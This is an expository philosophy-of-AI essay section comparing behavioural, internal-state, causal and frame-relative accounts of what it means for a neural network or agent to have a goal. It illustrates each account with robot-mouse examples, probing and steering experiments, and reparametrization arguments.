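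For a language model, the untested situations vastly outnumber the tested ones, and they may include the ones that matter most for safety. MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring goal-directedness under deliberate changes to the environment might help to separate goals that persist from goals that only happened to fit the test. They also think reverse engineering might have an advantage, because if researchers could work out the algorithm a network has learned, they might be able to tell which outcomes it is directed at before the situation that matters arises. This would be easy for the two mice, since researchers could read the sign in front of w before removing the cheese.

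## The view that a goal is an internal state that can be found and changed

A researcher who reads the sign in front of w learns something about the second mouse that they could not learn from any trial with cheese. Realists about goals hold that claims about goals are about facts of this kind. On their view, a goal is a state inside a system that carries information about an outcome and steers the system's actions toward it. Two systems can therefore behave identically in every situation and still have different goals. For example, a planner could have the goal of getting the cheese while Block's lookup table did not.

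Realists can't use the one-step proof of invariance, because it assumes that goals depend only on behaviour. If a goal is a state of the mechanism, a change of coordinates could in principle change the goal, so realists have to explain how the change affects that state. They also have to show that the state is a goal and not just information the system uses.

### Believing that there is cheese and wanting it

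Friedman and Duede, who criticize this approach to language models, say it requires a desire to be a state with causal powers and with content that the world can match or fail to match. The state must also dispose the system to act in ways that would make the world match that content if the system's beliefs were true.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a research programme for finding such states, which he treats as propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that the cheese is on the right. Interpretability researchers often look for concepts, but these aren't enough to identify an attitude. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers knew which, they would still need to find out whether the model believes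 it, wants it or only supposes it for the sake of argument. Chalmers is willing to use "goal" in an undemanding sense, in which a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees, so that researchers can look for goals without first settling whether AI systems have minds.

Davidson wanted to infer a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis posed a version of the problem in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the person. Chalmers adapts this to AI, where the interpreter has to work out a network's attitudes from its weights, activations, history and surroundings. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of those attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move.

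Theories of what gives a mental state its content usually rely on one or both of two principles, which Chalmers calls information and use. Under the information principle, a state represents what it reliably correlates with. Under the use principle, its content depends on the processing and behaviour it brings about. Researchers test for information with probes, and for use with interventions, in which they alter an activation and see what changes. Chalmers thinks that probing works for states like beliefs but doesn't obviously extend to goals. Training a probe requires examples labelled with the right answers. A researcher can look at a game board to see whether there is a black piece on a square, but can't label examples by goal without already knowing the system's goals.

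Suppose an engineer builds a third robot mouse that computes the same h = (c, w) as the first but has the readout weights (−2, 1), so it always runs away from the cheese. The probe (1, 0) recovers the cheese's side from either mouse without error, so it doesn't distinguish the mouse that seeks cheese from the one that avoids it. Changing c from +1 to −1 turns the first mouse left, toward where the cheese seems to be, and the third mouse right. So c looks like a belief about where the cheese is. If anything in the first mouse is a desire for cheese, it is the 2 in the readout. That fits another distinction Chalmers draws, between attitudes that are active at a given moment, which are held in a network's activations, and standing attitudes, which are held in its weights.

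### Translating the state

If someone rewrites the mouse with the matrix D, the realist can reply that the state moves with the coordinates. A steering vector v, which researchers add to an activation to change what the system does, is a direction and becomes Dv, while a probe p becomes pD⁻¹ as before. Then

(pD⁻¹)(Dh) = ph  and  Dh + Dv = D(h + v)

The translated probe gives the same reading, and adding the translated vector has the same effect on everything downstream, because the next weights first undo D. The claims "this probe reads the cheese's side" and "adding this vector sends the mouse left" are therefore covariant.

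One can express the attraction to cheese as a number that doesn't depend on the coordinates. Let v = (1, 0) be the direction in which the activation moves when the cheese moves to the right. Then Wv measures how strongly a step in that direction pushes the output toward "right". This number is 2 for the first mouse and −2 for the third. After the rewriting, it becomes (WD⁻¹)(Dv), which equals Wv. In a deep network the number varies from input to input, but the same cancellation holds for a small push at any given activation.

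So the realist has an answer, but covariance only makes a claim about an internal state well defined. It doesn't show that the state is a goal, because every direction in activation space can be translated in this way, including directions that encode nothing. The weights and activations may not even determine what the goal is about. Chalmers notes that on popular theories of content, content depends partly on a system's environment, so two identical networks in different environments might have different goals. This doesn't affect the translation, because a reparametrization doesn't change the environment.

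### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goal states in a network with 3.5 million parameters. Other researchers had trained it on mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

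About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that lines up roughly with the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out 11 of them by eye because their values tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they overwrote them with values from a run on another maze and checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. That move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They also set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in channel 55, to +5.5, and the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze.

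The researchers could only partly control the network. They scored each target square by the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to it. On 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 1% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably also tracks cheese in ways they had not found.

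A control experiment in Mini and colleagues' appendix gives weaker support. They overwrote channels with values from another maze and averaged the change in action probabilities over all the squares of 30 mazes. Overwriting the 11 cheese channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place in the other maze, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place in both. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The position of the cheese mattered only for the channels they had picked, but most of the effect remained even when the cheese had not moved. Mini and colleagues accept that the cheese's position made less difference than one would expect if the channels depended on nothing else.

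These interventions partly close the gap between locating a goal and showing that the system pursues it. The network went toward the place they marked rather than away from it, so its later layers must treat that place as a destination. But the interventions edited only the counterpart of c, and the attraction comes from what the later layers do with that counterpart.

Another of their experiments suggests the same conclusion. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. In many mazes, it had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The vector therefore seems to represent the presence of cheese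 at a particular spot, since a vector for wanting cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

The 2025 study *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* comes closer to editing the attraction itself. Its agent heads for places whose learned representations resemble that of its goal. When the experimenters edited the representations of one patch of a four-room maze, the agent often made a detour into the patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. After a different edit, the agent avoided a region and found other routes. One could say that the agent that made the detour mistook the patch for its goal, but the avoidance is harder to explain as a mistake about where the goal was.

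Some of Mini and colleagues' claims depend more on the choice of coordinates than others. In networks of this design, the channels pass through a ReLU next, so changing the weights without changing what the network computes can reorder and rescale the channels but can't mix them. Channel 55 might become channel 3, and an edit of 5.5 might become an edit of 55, but there would still be 11 cheese channels. A description that mixes channels could give a different number. If the 11 channels were exact copies, for example, one could keep the first and replace each of the others with its difference from the first. Those ten would then be zero everywhere, and a representation that looked redundant would occupy a single channel.

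The overwriting experiment can still be translated into new coordinates. Let P be the matrix that keeps the 11 channels and sets the other 117 to zero. Overwriting replaces h with h + P(g − h), where g is the activation from the other maze. In new coordinates P becomes DPD⁻¹, which generally no longer selects a list of channels. Describing the same experiment then requires specifying two sets of directions, one to overwrite and one to leave unchanged.

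### Changing what an agent seeks through its weights

Realists would like to find where an agent stores its current goal and replace that goal with another. *Searching for Goals* tested this on an agent of about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps to play Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft. Linear probes on the agent's activations were good at predicting which of several candidate goals it was pursuing, but probes on the raw game observations were just as good. Adding vectors from the activation probes to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

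The experimenters conclude that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals. Their comparison with raw observations is useful because it removes the main reason to think the probes had found anything beyond the input, but it can't show that the agent doesn't represent goals. An agent computes its activations from its observations, so the activations can't contain more information than the observations do. In the robot mouse, for example, c is just the observed side of the cheese, and it still steers the mouse.

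The failure to steer is also hard to interpret, because probes and steering vectors transform differently when the coordinates change. Using a probe as a steering vector therefore means running different experiments on equivalent networks. With the cheese on the right and the wall on the left, the first mouse's output is 3. Subtracting 1.2 times its probe (1, 0) from the activation lowers the output by 2.4, and the mouse still turns right. In the rewritten mouse, the probe is (1, −1), and subtracting 1.2 times it lowers the output by 3.6, so the mouse turns left. A steering vector computed by comparing activations, like Mini and colleagues' cheese vector, doesn't have this problem.

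Changing the weights worked much better. The experimenters trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and heavily penalised changes to the weights. They then copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fully retrained copy, averaged over 1,000 episodes. Agents altered this way hunted cows, crafted torches or built bridges across water.

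This is good evidence that what the agent pursues changed, since the agent did these things. It is weaker evidence about where the original agent's goals were stored. A small change can create a new tendency, and the experimenters suspect that they mostly strengthened reflexes, such as mining coal when coal is nearby. They found no common set of "goal weights" that they could adjust to produce any goal they chose, and each set seemed specific to one goal.

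*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a test psychologists use to tell goals from habits. An experimenter moves the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it was after the water, and if it keeps going there, it was following a habit. Abel and Ho argue that a goal, unlike a habit, combines flexibly with new knowledge. By this standard, Mini and colleagues' network resembles the rat with the habit when it runs to the top-right corner although the cheese is in view elsewhere, even though they describe the corner as a second goal. One could test the Craftax agent by blocking its usual way to the cows and seeing whether it finds another.

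Whether a change is confined to "a small subset of weights" also depends on the coordinates. Rewriting an attention head replaces its query weights W_Q with W_Q A, so if retraining altered a single entry of W_Q, the same change generally fills a whole row after the rewriting. Shuffling or rescaling units keeps the number of altered weights the same, but rescaling can change which of them altered most. Rescaling a ReLU unit by a factor of 10 can make changes to its incoming weights 100 times larger relative to changes to its outgoing ones. The Craftax method penalises changes by size and selects weights by size, so it could pick out different weights on an equivalent network. Transplanting every altered weight would produce the same agent in any coordinates. So would an edit of a given rank, which is the number of independent directions in the matrix of changes. Altering one entry is a change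 of rank 1, and its rank stays the same however many entries it fills after the rewriting.

### Maps and plans that researchers could read

The networks in both of these experiments learned their goals through training, but a language model can also get a goal from its prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the model GPT-OSS-20B move an agent around a grid with walls. The prompt contained the whole grid as text and an instruction to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The researchers recorded the model's activations just before and just after its written reasoning. A probe took an activation and a square's coordinates as input and classified the square as holding the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

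A conference poster by Arghal and colleagues gives results by grid size for activations recorded before the reasoning. Recall is the share of goal squares the nonlinear probe found, and precision is the share of squares it labelled "goal" that were correct.

| Grid | Nonlinear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, accuracy | Goal recall | Goal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 99% | 30% |
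| 9 × 9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 93% | 18% |
| 11 × 11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 83% | 15% |
| 13 × 13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 94% | 9% |
| 15 × 15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 87% | 7% |

The nonlinear probe almost always found the goal, but on the largest grids it labelled about 12 squares as the goal for every actual goal square. Its single best guess was, on average, less than two steps from the goal. Arghal and colleagues describe the map as coarse, which seems right.

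They also conclude from the linear probe's poor results that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but this doesn't follow. The linear probe adds a weighted sum of the activations to a weighted sum of the square's coordinates. The activations therefore shift every square's score by the same amount and can't change how the squares rank. The probe would fail to locate the goal even if the model stored the goal's coordinates as two plain numbers. The nonlinear probe's success is a sounder finding, and it holds under an invertible linear change of the activations' coordinates, because the probe's first layer can absorb D⁻¹.

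After the reasoning, the map was harder to decode, with overall accuracy falling from 75% to 60%, but the next move was easier to decode. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations afterwards. For longer plans the earlier activations were better, and the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Guessing uniformly would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but a decoder could beat that without using the activations by learning that routes through a grid often repeat the same move. A larger decoder did not consistently do better, which is some evidence that the decoder was not working out the route itself.

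Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's moves made sense on the map that the probe had decoded. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best available on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded one. They infer that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than from failing to pursue the goal. Realists hope for this kind of explanation, in which a belief and a goal together account for an action. However, slightly more of the moves, about 87%, were the best available on the real grid. Many squares also have two equally good moves, so a map with the goal slightly out of place would make some mistakes look correct by chance. A comparison with randomly displaced maps would show how many.

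Arghal and colleagues then tried to change the model's move by replacing activations with ones from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at one layer failed in all 456 attempts. Replacing them at all layers together worked, at the tokens that spell out the grid or just before the model's answer. When the new position called for the same move, the model kept its move in all 144 cases, so the replacement was not simply disrupting the model. But replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid. It changes where the goal is but doesn't change the model's wish to get there, if it has one.

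Behavioural tests by Arghal and colleagues suggest a better candidate for an internal goal. One set of grids had a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward it. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An internal state that draws the model toward keys would interest a realist more than a record of where the prompt put the goal, because collecting these keys doesn't help with the task.

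Researchers can also sometimes steer a model with a representation they cannot read. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), on models that control robots, treats reading and steering as separate problems. Probing tests whether a representation contains enough information to predict the effect of an action, and steering tests whether changing the representation can systematically alter that effect. Arghal and colleagues could read the goal's position from a single layer but not steer with it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found the opposite with function vectors, which researchers extract from a language model's activations on examples of a task and then add back in to make it perform that task. In tests across 12 tasks and six models, steering could work even where he found no trace of the task using a standard method of translating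 activations into words, contrary to his expectation.

A vector that steers a model's behaviour need not be the only state behind it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors drove the model's performance, but the two versions were nearly orthogonal. Rotating the residual stream preserves that angle, although a more general redescription would not. The paper also found other vectors that were more stable across formats. A realist who says that a model has one goal in both settings would need a state of this more stable kind, because the function vectors for the two formats may be different states.

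## The view that a goal is a role in a causal structure

If two nearly orthogonal vectors can produce the same performance, perhaps the goal is the causal role they share rather than either vector. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind similarly define mental states by their causes and effects. On this view, a system pursues an outcome if it stands in the right causal relations to that outcome, whatever its internal numerical values.

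### Systems that would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that has found its most profitable price fits this definition, because it would charge a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly will stop the water very well, but nobody thinks it is trying to, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The paper notes that the test in *Agents and Devices* looks only at what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock as an agent.

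Their own test uses a causal model, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. For each ordinary variable, they add a mechanism variable that specifies how it depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right (D). Because there is ice, the mouse's position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can change X by pushing the mouse once, or change the mechanism of X by changing the ice for every trial, which gives the mouse time to learn about it.

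The experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, lets the mouse finish learning, and checks whether its decision rule has changed.

| Experiment | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Ice usually reverses the choice (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
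| Getting cheese no longer depends on position; p changes | equal | equal | no reason to change |
| Position no longer depends on the choice; q changes | equal | equal | no reason to change |

The second and third rows show that the mouse's decision rule responds to the mechanisms of both X and U. The fourth shows that the mouse cares about the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore draw an arrow from each mechanism to the decision rule, but only the arrow from the mechanism of U is "terminal". It is terminal because the rule responds to that mechanism even when U has no further effects, and stops responding when the mouse's choice has no effects. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and one whose mechanism sends a terminal arrow is a utility. So the procedure identifies the mouse's choice as a decision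 made to get cheese, and its position as only a means to that end.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions. The main ones are that every agent responds optimally to each change, that no agent switches between equally good rules without a reason, and that experimenters can change the mechanisms freely. The proof also assumes that separate agents have separate utilities. When a human and a robot share one utility, the procedure identifies only one agent.

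None of the variables in the mouse's graph is a hidden unit. If a network chooses D, rewriting its weights without changing the function it computes does not change how D depends on its causes. The structural view therefore seems to be invariant under such rewriting, as the behavioural view is, while also distinguishing the firm from the rock.

### Which variables are in the graph

The result does depend on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues say themselves. They give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and correctness its utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller keeps the blueprint but leaves out correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. All three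 descriptions are reasonable, since a designer does choose a blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wants that thermometer to read correctly. (The next view of goals takes this dependence on a modeller's frame as its starting point.)

The goals attributed to a system also depend on how detailed the causal graph is, so a claim about its goal has to specify the graph. In actor-critic learning, a common way of training agents, one component (the critic) predicts the reward that each action will bring, and another (the actor) picks actions using these predictions. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in the detailed graph. The actor's utility is the critic's rating of its action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its prediction. Neither has reward itself as its utility. In a coarser graph that treats the two components as a unit, there is one agent, and it pursues reward.

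MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the paper doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese with or without mechanism variables, and the paper's procedure finds an agent only when they are included. Their own score, MEG, is the same for both versions. The objection is fair but limited, because the version with mechanisms carries information about what happens when someone permanently changes the ice or moves the cheese. MEG doesn't use that information, which MacDermott and colleagues list as its main drawback.

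### Reading beliefs into the states of a machine

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* requires experiments on the world. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) start instead from a complete description of the machine and ask whether one can consistently read its states as beliefs and its outputs as sensible actions.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of acting under uncertainty. It has a hidden state that produces sensor values and may change in response to actions. A reward depends on the hidden state and the action. The decision-maker sees only the sensor values and tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

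The machine has a set of states, a rule for moving from one state to the next when an input arrives, and a function ω that gives its output in each state. An interpretation supplies a POMDP and a map ψ, which assigns to every machine state m a probability distribution ψ(m) over the hidden states. Consistency makes two demands:

ψ(m′) = the Bayesian update of ψ(m), given the action ω(m) and the input i

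ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

Here m′ is any state the machine can move to from m on receiving i, and π* is an optimal policy for the POMDP. The first condition requires the machine's state changes to track how a Bayesian reasoner would update its beliefs, except on inputs to which those beliefs gave zero probability, where Bayes' rule is undefined. The second requires the machine to act optimally given those beliefs.

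*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) describes a machine that can be treated as a simple mouse. The mouse smells whiffs of cheese from the right or the left, and its state k is the number of whiffs from the right minus the number from the left. Suppose that a whiff comes from the side where the cheese is 75% of the time. Each whiff from the right then multiplies the odds that the cheese is on the right by 3, so ψ(k) should give odds of 3ᵏ to 1. (The formula in the paper must contain an error, because its two probabilities add up to one half.) This reasoner becomes an agent if the mouse faces right when k is at least 0 and left otherwise, and the POMDP awards a point for every moment spent facing the cheese. Facing the more likely side is optimal, so both demands hold. The mouse never receives these points, and there need not be any cheese,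 because the mouse's beliefs have to be consistent but can be false.

### Any relabelling is allowed

Now replace each state m with a new label σ(m), where σ can be any one-to-one correspondence. The relabelled machine moves from σ(m) to σ(m′) whenever the original moves from m to m′, and its output function is ω′ = ω∘σ⁻¹. Define the new interpretation map as

ψ′ = ψ∘σ⁻¹

Each new map translates the label back and then applies the old map. For every state, ψ′(σ(m)) = ψ(m) and ω′(σ(m)) = ω(m), so the two conditions on the new machine are the same equations as before and hold if the old ones did. For example, if the mouse stored n = 7 − k instead of k, we would read its odds as 3⁷⁻ⁿ to 1.

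For a neural network, σ could be multiplication by the matrix D, or a nonlinear map that no change of weights could imitate. The beliefs and the goal stay the same under every such map. This is an advantage over searching for a direction or a set of channels, where one has to check each time which changes the architecture allows.

The drawback is that a machine can have several interpretations that are not equivalent, and Virgo and colleagues stress that we can't tell from its dynamics which is correct. If whiffs came from the cheese's side 90% of the time, the odds would be 9ᵏ to 1, and the same mouse would still be consistent and optimal. So its state k = 2 could mean that it is 90% sure or nearly 99% sure. We can also swap the names of the two hidden states. Under that interpretation, the mouse wants to face away from the cheese and believes that most whiffs come from the wrong side. Virgo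 and colleagues leave open the possibility that something outside the machine could settle such questions, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for.

The definitions in Biehl and Virgo allow a more general construction, which gives every deterministic machine with finitely many inputs at least one consistent interpretation as a rational agent. The hidden state of the imagined world is an exact copy of the machine's own state, updated by the same rule from randomly chosen sensor values. The reward is 1 for doing whatever the machine does in that state and 0 for anything else. Both demands then hold automatically, although the machine's goal is only to do what it does anyway. McGregor and colleagues found the same sort of triviality when they looked at inputs and outputs alone, and adding the internal states hasn't removed it. Causal abstraction, a method of matching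 networks to algorithms, has a related problem when it allows every reversible map.

Some machines have too few interpretations instead. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a finite machine can jump from any state to any other on any input, however rarely, all its states must stand for the same beliefs. If a stray voltage could set a mouse's memory to any value, even once in a million years, the mouse would have no beliefs that ever changed. This happens because the definition requires exact Bayesian updating, and Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that it does not cover approximate reasoning. This seriously limits its use for trained networks, which rarely reason exactly. As it stands, the definition would usually exclude the natural interpretation of a deterministic network but always admit the artificial one.

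The internal states add information that behaviour can't supply. A second mouse could store the two counts separately and, like the first, face right whenever the right-hand count is at least as large. The two mice would always act alike. One can read the second as estimating how often whiffs come from the right. Starting with no opinion, it would estimate 67% after a single whiff from the right, and 50.5% after 51 from the right and 50 from the left. The first mouse is in the state k = 1 in both cases, so no map from its states to estimates could give both figures.

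On the other hand, the second mouse can have every belief that the first can, because one can subtract its counts and then apply the first mouse's map. The same reasoning applies to a lookup table whose state is the entire history of whiffs. Its states track the odds on the cheese just as well, so on this account the table has a goal if the counting mouse does. Someone who shares Block's intuition about lookup tables would have to require more than a consistent interpretation.

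### What further training would change

Biehl and Virgo ignore how a machine came about, but its history matters a great deal to Kenton and colleagues in *Discovering Agents*. They say an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process of designing it is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Similarly, a neural network policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, since it would need retraining to respond to a change in what its actions do, but the training process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

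If having a goal includes a disposition to adapt under further training, then rewriting a network could change its goals even if its function stays the same, because the two versions might learn differently. This conclusion is an inference from the definition, not a published refutation of it.

Take a network with two weights that computes f(x) = w₂·w₁·x. The input x is +1 if the cheese is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and the mouse turns right when the output is positive. Weights of (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x, and the second pair is just a rescaling of the first. Let g be the slope of the training loss with respect to the product w₂w₁. In one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, w₁ changes by −ηg·w₂ and w₂ changes by −ηg·w₁. If η is small, the product changes by about

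−ηg(w₁² + w₂²)

The bracket is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1), so the two networks learn at rates that differ by a factor of about 50, even though they compute the same function.

If we reverse the steering on both mice, they need f(x) = −x to reach the cheese. We retrain them to reduce ½(w₂w₁ + 1)² with a learning rate of 0.01. The slope g starts at 2. After one step, the weights (1, 1) become (0.98, 0.98), with a product of 0.9604, so that mouse still runs the wrong way. The weights (10, 0.1) become (9.998, −0.1), with a product of −0.9998, so that mouse has already adapted.

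The first mouse never learns to turn the right way, because its two equal weights receive equal updates and remain equal, so their product is a square and can't become negative. The product shrinks toward 0, but the mouse keeps turning the wrong way. An experimenter who reversed the steering and waited for learning to finish would find that only the second mouse adapts its policy, although no test of the original networks could have told them apart.

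The example doesn't contradict any theorem, because the proof in *Discovering Agents* assumes that agents respond optimally, and the stuck mouse doesn't. The example also depends on an exact tie. With weights of 1.001 and 0.999, the mouse would eventually learn to reverse, and a test run after learning had finished would give the same result as for the unbalanced mouse. But real retraining usually stops after a fixed number of steps, so the speed of learning can determine whether anyone sees the system adapt. Kenton and colleagues could also reply that their agent is the network together with its training process, and that rewriting the weights while leaving the training rule alone changes this larger system. That seems correct, but it means that such a goal doesn't belong to the network's function alone.

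### Lengths in weight space

The training rule treats the two mice differently because it relies on a notion of distance. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, explain this with a metric, a matrix G that determines how long each small step in weight space is. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent on weights θ follows

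dθ/dt = −G⁻¹∇L

where ∇L lists the slopes of the loss L. Plain gradient descent takes G to be the identity matrix I, which gives ordinary distances, and so G usually disappears from the formula.

When the coordinates change by a map with matrix of derivatives J, the slopes change by the chain rule and the metric should become J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. If both change, training follows the same path in either description. Standard software changes the slopes but leaves the metric as I. Kristiadi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training in the old coordinates with a different metric, JᵀJ. They analyse changes of coordinates, which are passive transformations, and leave symmetries of the network for future work. But rescaling the mouse's weights doesn't change the loss, so the same algebra applies.

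For the mouse, J multiplies w₁ by 10 and w₂ by 0.1. To carry the metric along, the rewritten network must use a learning rate 100 times larger for w₁ and 100 times smaller for w₂. The product of its weights then changes in proportion to 100·w₂² + 0.01·w₁², which is 1 + 1 = 2, as in the original. A claim about how a network would adapt is therefore covariant if the learning rule is translated together with the weights.

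If the learning rule stays fixed, plain gradient descent follows the same path after a change of parameters only when the change is orthogonal (JᵀJ = I). Shuffling hidden units, flipping the signs of tanh units, and rotating queries and keys all preserve the path. Rotating a transformer's residual stream also preserves it, if the normalization gains are already part of the weight matrices. Rescaling ReLU units or changing queries and keys by an arbitrary invertible matrix does not preserve it.

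Some other training rules depend less on how the weights are described. Natural gradient descent uses the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's outputs, and this metric transforms correctly when the weights are redescribed. However, Kristiadi and colleagues point out that in networks with more weights than they need, some steps have zero length under this metric, so its matrix has no inverse. This happens even in the two-weight mouse, where one can raise w₁ and lower w₂ without any effect. With a generalised inverse, the product moves at the same rate for both pairs of weights. In practice, people usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix I, which makes the update depend on ordinary distances between weights again. Adding 1·I here gives rates of 0.67 and 0.99.

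None of this applies to a system that adapts through its inputs. If a robot mouse with frozen weights can use its memory to learn within a few runs that its steering is reversed, that ability is part of its policy. Any rewriting that preserves the policy also preserves the ability. Kenton and colleagues could count such a mouse as an agent without including its training.

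## The view that goals exist only relative to a frame

Whether the robot mouse is an agent by itself, or only together with its training process, depends on where we draw the system's boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on such choices. They call a full set of these choices a reference frame, and argue that a system has agency only relative to a frame, much as a train passenger has a speed only relative to the train or the ground.

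### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel and colleagues start from a definition of agency taken largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. Under this definition, an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making an arbitrary choice.

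The boundary of a thermostat could enclose only the sensor and the switch, or the heater as well. For an agent that runs on a neural network, it could enclose every layer or only the last few. This choice affects which rewritings change the agent's policy. The matrix D doesn't change the policy if the boundary encloses the mouse's whole network, but it does if the boundary encloses only the readout, because the agent's observations are then the two numbers in h. Given the numbers (0, 1), the original readout (2, 1) produces 1 and turns the mouse right, while the rewritten readout (2, −1) produces −1 and turns it left. This doesn't contradict the one-step proof of invariance, which assumed that inputs keep their meaning, but anyone who draws the boundary around the readout has to translate the observations too.

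Finding the source of an action requires a list of possible causes. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. Whether a thermostat is the source of its actions may depend on whether the list includes the person who set the dial. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues, who say that their method finds agents relative to a choice of variables.

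The goal condition requires choosing a principle to exclude silly goals, because we can describe anything with outputs as if it pursued something. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. The possible principles include simplicity and Dennett's test of whether the goal helps us predict the system.

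A thermostat is adaptive in the sense that its output changes with its input. It heats a cold room and stops when the room is warm. But it always responds to the same temperature in the same way, so one could equally say that it follows a fixed rule and never adapts.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a reference frame because each condition for agency depends on one. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame, and a proof that agency depends on one, to later work.

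Some of these choices are less troubling than others. Moving the boundary changes which object we are asking about. A suitcase weighs more with its contents than without them, but that doesn't make weight arbitrary. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone. The puzzle about adaptivity seems to come from two meanings of one word, since the thermostat adapts in one sense but not the other, and both statements are true. The goal condition is harder to deal with because two people can agree about the boundary, the causes and the meanings of their words, and still disagree about whether the broken thermostat has a goal.

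Even there, the argument doesn't justify the word "arbitrary". Several principles can exclude silly goals, but that doesn't show they are equally good. Abel and colleagues ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one. If it is, judgements about goals would still depend on a frame, but the choice of frame would not be arbitrary.

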